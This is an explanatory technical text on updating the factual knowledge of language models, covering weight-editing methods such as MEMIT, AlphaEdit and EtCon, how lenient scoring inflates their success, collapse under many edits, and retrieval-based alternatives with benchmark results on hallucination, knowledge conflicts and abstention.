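For a few edits, preparation takes nearly all the time. MEMIT could make the three changes at Home Depot in about 8 seconds, after 36 hours of computing $C$. A developer can reuse $C$ for later edits to the same model but has to compute it again for a new one.

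Gupta and colleagues showed that most of this work is unnecessary. MEMIT's original software ran the model on about 44 million tokens for every layer it edited. The formula needs only enough independent keys to make the matrix invertible, which is about as many keys as there are numbers in each key. Using this minimum made the edits worse, but using twice as many, about 32,000 tokens, worked nearly as well as 44 million for GPT-J.

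Llama 2 7B needed more than the minimum, so Gupta and colleagues recommend using ten times that amount. This is still less than 0.4 per cent of the original amount, and would cut the time for GPT-J from 36 hours to under ten minutes. They tested single edits and batches but not long sequences, where a rough estimate of $C$ might do more harm.

### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues objected that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. A layer can matter for recalling a fact even if writing a new value there would not override the old one.

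Some of Meng and colleagues' results support the objection. When they fine-tuned single feed-forward layers on 50 facts, layer 1 worked best in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 worked best in GPT-J. Causal tracing had pointed to layers around 18 in GPT-2 XL and layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The best layer therefore depends on the editing method as well as the model. Some researchers skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used ROME at a software toolkit's default layer, although earlier tracing may have influenced that default.

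Other experiments show that tracing is still useful for choosing which region of the model to edit. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. MEMIT edits were considerably worse in late layers, where tracing had found little effect, than in the layers tracing had identified. These results predate the objection, and they are averages over many facts, so they don't show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

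Individual facts can differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", but ROME always edits at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues also suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing could identify the right region without ranking the layers within it, which would reconcile their results with the objection. An engineer can use tracing to narrow the search and then compare trial edits at several layers.

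An edit can succeed even if the chosen layer didn't hold the old fact, because a strong new value in one layer can outweigh what the other layers still contribute about Ted Decker.

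## Whether edited facts hold up in use

Studies of editing methods often report success rates above 90 per cent, but the rates fall when an edited model has to write its own answers. For one method and model, the rate was 99 per cent under the usual test procedure and 20 per cent without it. Even a model that states a new fact may fail to use it in reasoning, and a long series of edits can ruin a model.

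### How the usual tests inflate success

Most studies report efficacy (another name for reliability), generalization and locality. These are sensible goals, but the common ways of scoring them are lenient. Some studies count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. By this rule, an edit passes if the model gives the new answer, "Richard McPhail", a probability of 2 per cent and the old one, "Ted Decker", 1 per cent, even if it would name somebody else when asked.

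Many studies also use teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. Suppose McPhail's name consists of the tokens "Richard", "Mc" and "Phail", and an edited model still begins its answer with "Ted". The test marks this token wrong but then feeds the model "Richard". The model continues with "Mc" and "Phail" and gets two of the three tokens right, although a user would have read "Ted Decker". Tests may also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any false text after that point.

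*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to these problems, and later studies have measured the difference. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored edits to Llama 3 8B both ways on ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) did the same for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ZsRE and another set, MQuAKE.

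| Model and questions | Editing method | Success with correct tokens supplied (%) | Success in the model's own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | None | 45.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 98.4 | 35.4 |
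| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 20.1 |

The unedited model in the first row scored 46 per cent, which shows how much teacher forcing inflates scores. The last row may understate how well the edits worked. The MQuAKE edits used unfinished sentences, and the same edited model got 39 per cent right when the researchers asked about the facts in full questions.

Results can differ widely even between studies that let the model write its own answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, found that AlphaEdit succeeded on only 18.7 per cent of ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 78.0 per cent in Gu and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues made their 1,000 edits one at a time, while Gu and colleagues describe applying edits in groups. Li and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers, but that can't explain the gap, because AI grading gave AlphaEdit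 an even higher score in Gu and colleagues' test, 84.4 per cent.

### Facts that follow from an edit

An edit should also change the answers that depend on the new fact. Two benchmarks from 2023 test this. RippleEdits asks about facts that follow from an edit, and MQuAKE includes questions that need the edited fact as one step in a chain. For Home Depot, such a chain might be:

1. Home Depot's chief executive is Richard McPhail (the edited fact).
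2. McPhail joined the company in 2005.
3. The US president in 2005 was George W. Bush.

The test question would be "Who was US president when Home Depot's chief executive joined the company?" It doesn't mention McPhail, so the model has to supply his name itself. A model that still starts from Decker will get the wrong year.

Models edited with 2023 methods could often recall an edited fact but failed on most of the MQuAKE questions that depended on it. Models edited with newer methods still fail on most of them. The table gives Li and colleagues' results, including those for their own method, EtCon. The unedited model's scores count the old answers as correct.

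| Model | Edited fact (%) | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) | Four steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 69.1 | 36.2 | 85.4 |
| Fine-tuning of selected layers | 19.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |

EtCon's model answered 24 per cent of the two-step questions. It should have answered at least 37 per cent (0.541 × 0.691) if it used new facts as readily as it states them and handled the rest of each chain as well as before. This estimate is rough, because the new chains may lead to less familiar facts than the old ones. Jung and colleagues report similar results: their own method answered 17 to 18 per cent of multi-step questions correctly, compared with about 8 per cent for AlphaEdit.

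### Negated sentences and true/false questions

A question about the edited fact itself can also show that an edit is shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods descended from ROME, with 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The researchers then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should not complete with "English".

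Edited models often gave the new answer even when the prompt was negated. After AlphaEdit's changes to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 94 per cent of ordinary ZsRE prompts and 88 per cent of negated ones. When the edits were themselves negated statements, such as that a person's language is *not* English, the model still answered 87 per cent of ordinary prompts with the edited word.

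These methods fail here partly because they compute an edit's key from the text up to the end of the subject's name, so the key for "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit pushes the model towards "English" in both cases, and only later parts of the network can take the negation into account.

Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts on Wiki-Counterfact. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, so editing may not cause every error.

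They also turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave the new answer to 70 per cent of MQuAKE prompts but judged only 15 per cent of the statements correctly. Random guessing would get half of them right, so the model apparently rejected most of the facts it had just repeated.

### Choosing between the old and the new answer

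Gu and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions that included both the old and new answers, and told it to choose from its own memory. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. In some versions of the test, they added a passage that supported one of the answers. The table shows how often the model chose the new answer.

| Editing method | No passage (%) | Passage supporting the old answer (%) | Passage supporting the new answer (%) |
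|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

AlphaEdit clearly changed the model's choices, while RLEdit and UltraEdit hardly did, even though models edited with them had written the new answer to more than half of the questions. On reworded questions, models edited with UltraEdit also typically gave the new answer only about 2.7 times ($e^{0.99}$) the token probability of the old one, whereas the ratio for AlphaEdit was in the tens of thousands.

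Listing the old answer may itself make the model more likely to choose it. But users also mention old answers, for example when they ask whether Ted Decker still runs Home Depot. An old news article in the prompt would be worse, since a passage supporting the old answer overrode even AlphaEdit's changes. A passage supporting the new answer had more effect on an unedited model than any of the edits had on their own.

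Companies change their chief executives repeatedly, so Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts three times. They inserted 1,000 correct answers, replaced them with false ones, and then restored the correct ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answers 79 per cent of the time after the first round but only 57 per cent after the third, so some effects of the earlier edits remained after the last one.

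### Training on synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared editing, prompting, and training on synthetic documents, which a language model writes as if the new fact were true. They tested whether the model used the fact in estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the fact when told to scrutinize its answer or when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the fact in the same way as genuine knowledge.

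Prompting and direct edits to the weights did not implant facts deeply by these standards, but training on synthetic documents often did. It failed for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, which remained fragile and were represented differently from genuine knowledge inside the network. A change of chief executive doesn't contradict such basic knowledge, so training on synthetic documents should suit that update better than a direct edit. This training resembles EntiGraph's method for teaching models new texts, and it takes far more compute than changing one matrix.

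### Why thousands of edits can ruin a model

Edits interfere with one another because their keys overlap, and they can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In Jung and colleagues' tests, a series of MEMIT edits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the science questions of the ARC benchmark from 80 to 24 per cent. Its score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, fell from 50 per cent to zero.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace this collapse to the growth of the edited weights. They compared sequential editing, which makes edits one at a time, with batch editing, which calculates a single change for all the facts together. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, but batch editing still worked with 10,000.

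The reason lies in the matrix by which these methods divide each change. Sequential MEMIT divides every edit by a matrix that reflects the original knowledge but not the earlier edits. The changes don't get smaller, so their total can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$. AlphaEdit adds the keys of all earlier edits to this matrix. The limit on the size of each change then shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the limit on their sum grows like the logarithm of $t$. In batch editing, the sum of all the edits and the matrix that divides it grow at the same rate, so the total change stays below a fixed limit. With all constants set to 1, the limits after 10,000 edits are

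$$t=10{,}000\qquad 1+\ln t\approx 10.2\qquad 1$$

These limits assume that the keys and the gaps between old and new values don't grow. But sequential methods calculate both from the already edited model, so larger weights can produce larger changes, which enlarge the weights further. This can explain why a model often works for thousands of edits and then fails suddenly. When the researchers added the keys of earlier edits to MEMIT, for example, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the model lost both the edited facts and its general language ability.

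### Making single edits add up to a batch

Facts don't all change on the same day, so batch editing alone is no solution. Liu and colleagues therefore derived a sequential update that gives the same result as a batch. For a new edit with key $k$ and value $v$, it is

$$W_{j+1}=W_j+(v-W_jk)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where $A_{j+1}$ is the sum of MEMIT's matrix $C_0$ and $kk^{\top}$ for every edit so far, including the new one. The software keeps a copy of the original model and calculates every key and value from it.

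In a memory with a single weight, making two edits in a batch gives the same result as making them one at a time. If the weight starts at 0, $C_0$ is 1, and both edits have key 1, with values 1 and 3, a batch edit sets the weight to (1 + 3)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 4/3. Making the edits one at a time first sets the weight to 1/2, then adds (3 − 1/2)/3, which also gives 4/3. The equivalence is exact for one layer but only approximate when a change in one layer alters the keys in the next, as it does in MEMIT.

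Applied to MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, the method gave these results after 1,000 and 10,000 single edits.

| Measure | CounterFact: 1,000 edits (%) | CounterFact: 10,000 edits (%) | ZsRE: 1,000 edits (%) | ZsRE: 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Reworded prompts | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

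The method largely prevents collapse at this scale, but the edits are still shallow. On CounterFact, they failed on half of the reworded prompts, and locality was poor from the start. The success rate measures whether the new answer has the highest probability, so it doesn't show how often the model would write that answer unaided.

### Can more edits make a model more stable?

Ma and colleagues found that, with RLEdit and UltraEdit, early edits can make later ones more successful. The model did better on the second half of a long series of edits when the first half had been made before it than when the second half was made alone. They attribute this to a standardization step that both methods share, which they call lifelong normalization. As edits accumulate, the mean and standard deviation used in this step become more accurate. The changes to the weights then stay moderate in size and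 point in nearly unrelated directions, so they interfere less with each other.

Based on this analysis, Ma and colleagues developed StableEdit, which first makes some practice edits to get good statistics and corrects for correlations between the standardized numbers. They ran it for up to two million edits. When they removed the normalization, the edits had almost no effect. Mistral 7B gave 39.1 per cent of the new answers, the same as before any editing, so the method had failed to teach the facts but had not destroyed the model.

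These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who studied methods descended from ROME. Ma and colleagues also found that MEMIT had failed completely after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit scored 86 per cent on ZsRE but only 6 per cent on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. Both studies conclude that stability depends on controlling the size of the changes, which they do in different ways.

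On WikiBigEdit, StableEdit's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 81 per cent after about 17,000 edits to 72 per cent after 500,000, so the title of Ma and colleagues' paper, "More edits, more stable", is too strong as a general rule. The theory also limits the size of each change but not their total. If 10,000 changes of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, they add up to a change of length 100.

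The scoring may also overstate how well these methods work. The unedited Llama 3 8B scores 37 per cent on ZsRE in this study, but it scored 18 per cent in Gu and colleagues' test, where it had to write its own answers. Stability is also weak evidence that an edit has changed the model deeply. UltraEdit remains stable over very long series of edits, but it barely changed which answer the model chose in the multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit changed the model's choices far more and did more damage to unrelated knowledge.

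### Two proposed repairs

EtCon, which first appeared in December 2025, follows each edit with reinforcement learning. To make the edit, the model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the software replaces the final answer with the new one. Fine-tuning on this text changes only selected feed-forward layers and stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. The model then writes complete answers of its own, and the reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, rewards those that reach the new answer without adding the old one or contradicting themselves.

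Neither step works alone. On CounterFact, Li and colleagues got a success rate of 3 per cent from fine-tuning alone and 67 per cent from both steps together. On ZsRE, reinforcement learning without an edit raised the rate only from 3 to 5 per cent, probably because the model rarely produced an answer worth rewarding. Adding reinforcement learning also raised AlphaEdit's success on ZsRE from 19 to 50 per cent, but it could not restore a model that had already collapsed.

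GLIME, an editing method that Jung and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains the model on the new fact together with pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated requests. These pairs help preserve the model's general behavior. During each edit, GLIME also retrains the model on a few earlier edits and removes the part of each change that would disturb them.

Without the reply pairs, the success rate hardly changed, but the share of correct multiple-choice answers about edited facts fell from 63 to 1 per cent. Random guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer in the required form. Some apparent improvements in using new facts may therefore come from preserving the model's ordinary skills.

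The table gives the scores for both methods when the models write their own answers. The studies used different tests and graders, so the scores don't show which method is better.

| Method, model and questions | New answer (%) | Reworded question (%) | Unrelated question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EtCon, Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |
| EtCon, Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 69.4 | 60.8 | 24.4 |
| GLIME, Llama 3.1 8B, MQuAKE | 83.0 | 80.0 | 37.9 |
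| GLIME, Llama 3.1 8B, ZsRE | 67.0 | 59.8 | 13.3 |
| GLIME, Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 41.7 | 37.3 | 9.3 |

Both repairs help, but neither is close to dependable. In its best ZsRE result, EtCon failed on about one in four edited questions after 1,000 edits, and on about four in ten after 3,000. Llama 3 8B answered 38.6 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly before the edits, and it lost more than a fifth of those answers afterwards. All these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A developer could still use editing for a few urgent corrections, but would have to test each one with reworded questions, questions about its consequences and challenges to the model's answer, and repeat those tests after every later edit.

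## Answering from documents, search and stored memories

In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, one passage in the prompt changed an unedited model's answers more than any edit to its weights did. Retrieval-augmented generation relies on this effect and leaves the weights unchanged, so an update can't overwrite anything stored in them.

### From question to cited answer

A retrieval system for company news works in six steps, and each can go wrong:

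1. Index: The software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. If nobody has added the announcement about Home Depot, no search will find it. A badly placed split can also separate McPhail's name from the date on which he takes over.
2. Query: The model or another program turns the user's question into a search. "Home Depot chief executive" is a good query, but a model that already has an answer in mind may search for "Ted Decker Home Depot" and find mostly articles about Decker.
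3. Rank: The software compares the query's vector with those of the passages and puts the closest first. An article from 2022 about Decker's appointment may match the query as well as the one about McPhail's.
4. Insert: The top few passages go into the prompt. The right one may be just below the limit.
5. Answer: The model may ignore the passage and name Decker, or misread it and make McPhail chair of the board as well.
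6. Cite: The model may link to the real announcement but attach a claim that isn't in it, such as the board's reasons for choosing McPhail.

Ranking is a particular problem for facts that have just changed, because old articles far outnumber new ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the matching passages date from after the appointment, and the ranking takes no account of dates. The chance that the top five include at least one of them is then only about

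$$1-0.98^5\approx 0.10$$

Giving priority to recent documents solves this but makes it harder to answer who ran the company in 2024.

Assistants that search the web follow the same steps with a search engine's index. They can also read the first results, change the query and search again.

### What an update costs

Adding or replacing a document updates such a system, which can use the new text to answer the next question. If the document is wrong, removing it removes its effect on later answers. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found traces of earlier edits in a model's weights after they had restored the original facts.

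The model has to read the passages again for every question. At 1,500 words, they add about 2,000 tokens to the prompt, or 2 billion tokens for a million questions. Training takes a fixed amount of computation, however many questions follow. The expanded announcement about Home Depot came to 175,000 tokens, and the model would train on it twice. If training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it, training would take as much as reading the passages for about 525 questions.

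The calculation that training becomes cheaper after that many questions about Home Depot leaves out the costs of writing the synthetic text, checking the model for damage and repeating its post-training. If an assistant gets few questions about a company, the savings may never cover these costs.

Retrieval also adds a delay, because the search has to run and the model then has to read the results, sometimes several times in a row. The index needs upkeep too, because a neglected one can fill up with old, slightly different copies of the same article, like the training data that Cheng and colleagues examined.

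### HalluHard: do the sources support the answer?

Search nearly solves the problem of answering short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA correctly. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark of longer answers on specialized subjects. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts require the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

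A checking system based on GPT-5 mini extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. It checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the system instead looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds even one.

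To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the first three fields and checked five claims per answer, up to 1,500 claims per field. They used all 200 programming conversations. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 with search (%) | GPT-5.2 with reasoning (%) | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search (%) |
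|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by about 16 percentage points. Reasoning alone had lowered GPT-5.2's by only 5 points, from 58.8 per cent. The rate rose with search only for Claude on programming and GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and both increases are small enough to be due to chance. For 600 programming answers, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.6 points, even if all answers are independent.

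These percentages can include true claims, because a claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong source for it, which is easy to do from memory. The average also combines percentages of individual claims with percentages of whole programming answers. Both models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence of the effect of search than of how often current assistants err.

For research papers, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often the source failed to support the claim when the reference was correct.

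| Model | False references (%) | Unsupported content (%) | Unsupported despite a correct reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | ≈74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | ≈24 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | ≈66 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 | ≈49 |

Search removed most of the invented references from both models' answers. But when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper, the paper still failed to support the claim about half the time. A reader who only checks that the link works will miss these errors.

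One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited encyclopedic sources more often, so Claude's lower rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

The checking system makes mistakes too. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims about research papers. It agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0 per cent of references but only 87.9 per cent of judgments about content, where the students agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. The system is accurate enough to show that search helped greatly, but small differences it finds between models may not be real.

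Early errors can also persist through a conversation. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, because the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt. Hallucination rates generally rose from turn to turn in the three fields with citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

### When a document contradicts the weights

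A retrieved document about McPhail contradicts what GPT-6 Astra learned about Decker, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. In a simplified picture, attention copies "Richard" from the document to the end of the prompt, while other parts of the network supply "Ted" from the weights. The model adds up the contributions to each name, and the name with the higher total is the more likely answer.

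Models often follow the document they are given. In Gu and colleagues' test, the unedited model did so whether the passage supported the new answer or the old one. This also makes models vulnerable to false documents. The 2024 study *ClashEval* found that leading models often replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one from the prompt. They did this more often when their confidence in their own answer was lower, and less often when the document's claim was wildly implausible. This pattern is sensible, but it gives little protection against a believable error such as an outdated name.

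How far a model should trust a document depends on the source as well as on its own confidence. On the earlier estimate, a model with a cutoff in April 2026 should be 91 per cent sure at the end of December that Decker is still chief executive. Suppose a reliable newspaper would report McPhail's appointment with a probability of 0.9 if there had been a change, and 0.001 if there had not. After reading such a report, the model should believe in the change with a probability of

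$$\frac{0.09\times 0.9}{0.09\times 0.9+0.91\times 0.001}\approx 0.99$$

If the text comes from a website that has a 0.1 probability of falsely reporting a change, the result is only 0.47, and the model should look for a better source. A fixed rule, such as always following the document, would treat the two cases the same way.

Web searches often return documents that disagree. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions whose search results are conflicting, noisy or unhelpful. On the hardest set, models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, answered almost no questions correctly. Finding documents therefore isn't enough if the model can't tell which one to believe. The set targets questions that such models fail, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary searches mislead them.

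### When the documents don't contain the answer

Retrieved text can be accurate and relevant but still not answer the question. The announcement of McPhail's appointment, for instance, may not explain why the board preferred him to other candidates. *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such cases from those where the text contains everything needed for a definite answer. It found that leading models did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't.

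Newer models still differ in this respect. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the consultancy AIMultiple updated in August 2026, tests models with requests for a figure that a long document does not contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 100 per cent, but it worked as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. This is one company's test of one kind of missing information, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

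Training can make models decline more often. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from five Wikipedia passages or reply "I don't know". For an answer with confidence $c$, measured as the average probability of its tokens, the reward is

$$1-0.5(1-c)^2\ \text{if correct}\qquad -1-0.5c^2\ \text{if wrong}$$

A wrong answer therefore costs 1.41 points at 90 per cent confidence and 1.05 at 30 per cent.

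The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. The software uses the numbers of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability $q$ that the model would be right less than half the time. The reward is $0.5(2q-1)$. If one attempt is right and five are wrong, $q$ is 0.94 and the reward is 0.44. If five are right and one is wrong, the reward is −0.44. TruthRL, the simpler method, always gives abstaining a reward of zero.

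Zhang and colleagues published accuracy among answered questions and two combined scores. These imply the following results per 100 questions, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 42 | 20 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 |
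| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 38 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CalibraRL | 40 | 19 | 41 |

Even with five passages, models that always answered were wrong nearly half the time. For Llama, CalibraRL gave six fewer wrong answers than TruthRL but also six fewer correct ones, so the two methods are equally good if avoiding an error matters as much as giving a correct answer. For Qwen, CalibraRL was clearly better, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

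The experiment doesn't show that the models learned to recognize insufficient documents, because the reward for abstaining is the same whether the passages lack the answer or the model misreads them. A direct test would be to remove the passage with the answer and check whether the model declines to answer. Damani and colleagues removed relevant paragraphs when they trained a model with RLCR, but they measured its confidence, not how often it declined.

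### Memories beside the original weights

Some knowledge editors also leave the original weights unchanged and keep new facts in a separate memory. For each question, they have to check whether a stored fact applies. The model gives its old answer if the memory is used too rarely, but using it too often can cause errors on related questions, such as naming McPhail as chief executive of Lowe's.

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores each edit as text. A trained classifier compares the user's question with every stored edit and estimates the probability that each applies. If the highest probability is above one half, a second, usually smaller model answers the question with that edit in its prompt. Otherwise the original model answers. If an edit changes who runs Home Depot, the classifier should accept "Who runs Home Depot?" and reject "Who runs Lowe's?" It is harder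 to recognize that the edit also matters to a question about when Home Depot's chief executive joined the company.

GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues in 2022, stores vectors instead of text. For each edit, it records the network's internal vector at one layer as a key $k_i$ and trains a replacement output $v_i$ that leads to the new answer. Each key also has a radius $\epsilon_i$. If $h$ is the vector for the current question and $k_i$ is the closest key, the layer's output becomes

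$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if }\lVert h-k_i\rVert<\epsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. With a radius of 3, a question at a distance of 2 gets the stored output and one at a distance of 4 doesn't. When a new edit falls near an old one, the software enlarges the old radius if both have the same answer and shrinks it if they conflict. A small radius protects other facts but misses many rewordings, since these can produce quite different vectors.

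WISE, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, copies one of a feed-forward layer's matrices and makes all edits in the copy. It then compares what the original matrix $W$ and the copy $W'$ would do with the current activations $a$:

$$\Delta=\lVert(W'-W)\,a\rVert$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold, the network uses the copy. Training raises the difference for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones. In the first worked edit from the section on knowledge editing, the difference is 1.41 for the edited key $(1,0)$, 0.85 for $(0.6,0.8)$ and 0 for $(0,1)$. A threshold of 1 would stop the edit from affecting the other two keys. For a long series of edits, WISE trains different parts of the copy separately, then merges them, but all the facts still share one matrix and can interfere with one another.

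Cartridges, introduced by Eyuboglu and colleagues in 2025, store whole collections of documents. When a transformer reads a text, its attention layers save vectors for every token to use when processing later tokens. For a long document, these vectors take up a lot of memory. A Cartridge is a much smaller set of such vectors. To make one, researchers have the model generate conversations about the documents, then train the vectors until the model makes about the same predictions with the Cartridge as with the full text in its prompt.

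The developer or a retrieval program decides when to load a Cartridge, which has no classifier or threshold of its own. Attention then determines how much each token draws on it. Cartridges suit a handbook that thousands of users consult, because the training compute is spread over many questions. They are a poor fit for daily news, since every correction requires more training. Readers also have no text to check, because a Cartridge consists of compressed vectors.

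### Is search a substitute for updating the weights?

Retrieval works well for a single changed fact, such as a new chief executive, because the update takes effect at once, has a source that users can inspect, and doesn't harm unrelated answers. It can also help a model answer questions that take several steps, on which edited models often fail. To find the year Home Depot's chief executive joined the company, for example, a model can search for the chief executive's name, then for the year that person joined, and write down each result before it continues.

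However, a model must know enough to search well. If a user asks for a letter to Ted Decker, Home Depot's chief executive, the model has no obvious reason to check whether he still has the job. Knowledge matters even more in medicine. If a model doesn't know that doctors have stopped recommending a treatment, it may search for the right dose without checking whether patients should still take it. Its advice will then be bad even if every document it finds is accurate.

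In their second experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions without search, including some about invented artworks and papers and others about obscure real ones. The models tended to decline questions about invented items but guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave slight traces in the training data, which make a guess seem worthwhile. If a model uses the same sense of familiarity to decide when to search, it may be especially likely to skip the search for obscure real subjects. The experiment did not test how models decide when to search.

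Developers could avoid the problem by making the model search every time, but this would use more tokens, take longer and expose the model to more misleading pages. Background knowledge would still help the model understand the results. In the EntiGraph experiment, training on synthetic texts about the articles raised accuracy even when the model also had retrieved passages, though only by about two percentage points.

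Large changes are another reason to update the weights. When a programming language gets a new version, hundreds of functions may change together, and a programmer's request may involve dozens of them. Searching for each one is slow, and the model will only look up a function if there is some sign that it has changed. Search is better suited to appointments and prices, because they change often and a single document usually answers the question.

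For such facts, a developer can compare the cost of a search with the risk of an outdated answer. If the stored name has a 9 per cent chance of being out of date and a search costs one cent, searching is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would cost more than about 11 cents, assuming the search finds the right name. The comparison requires a good estimate of which facts change and how fast. The 12 language models that Pletenev and colleagues tested were worse at recognizing changeable facts than a small classifier trained for the purpose, so it may be better to let separate software decide when to search.
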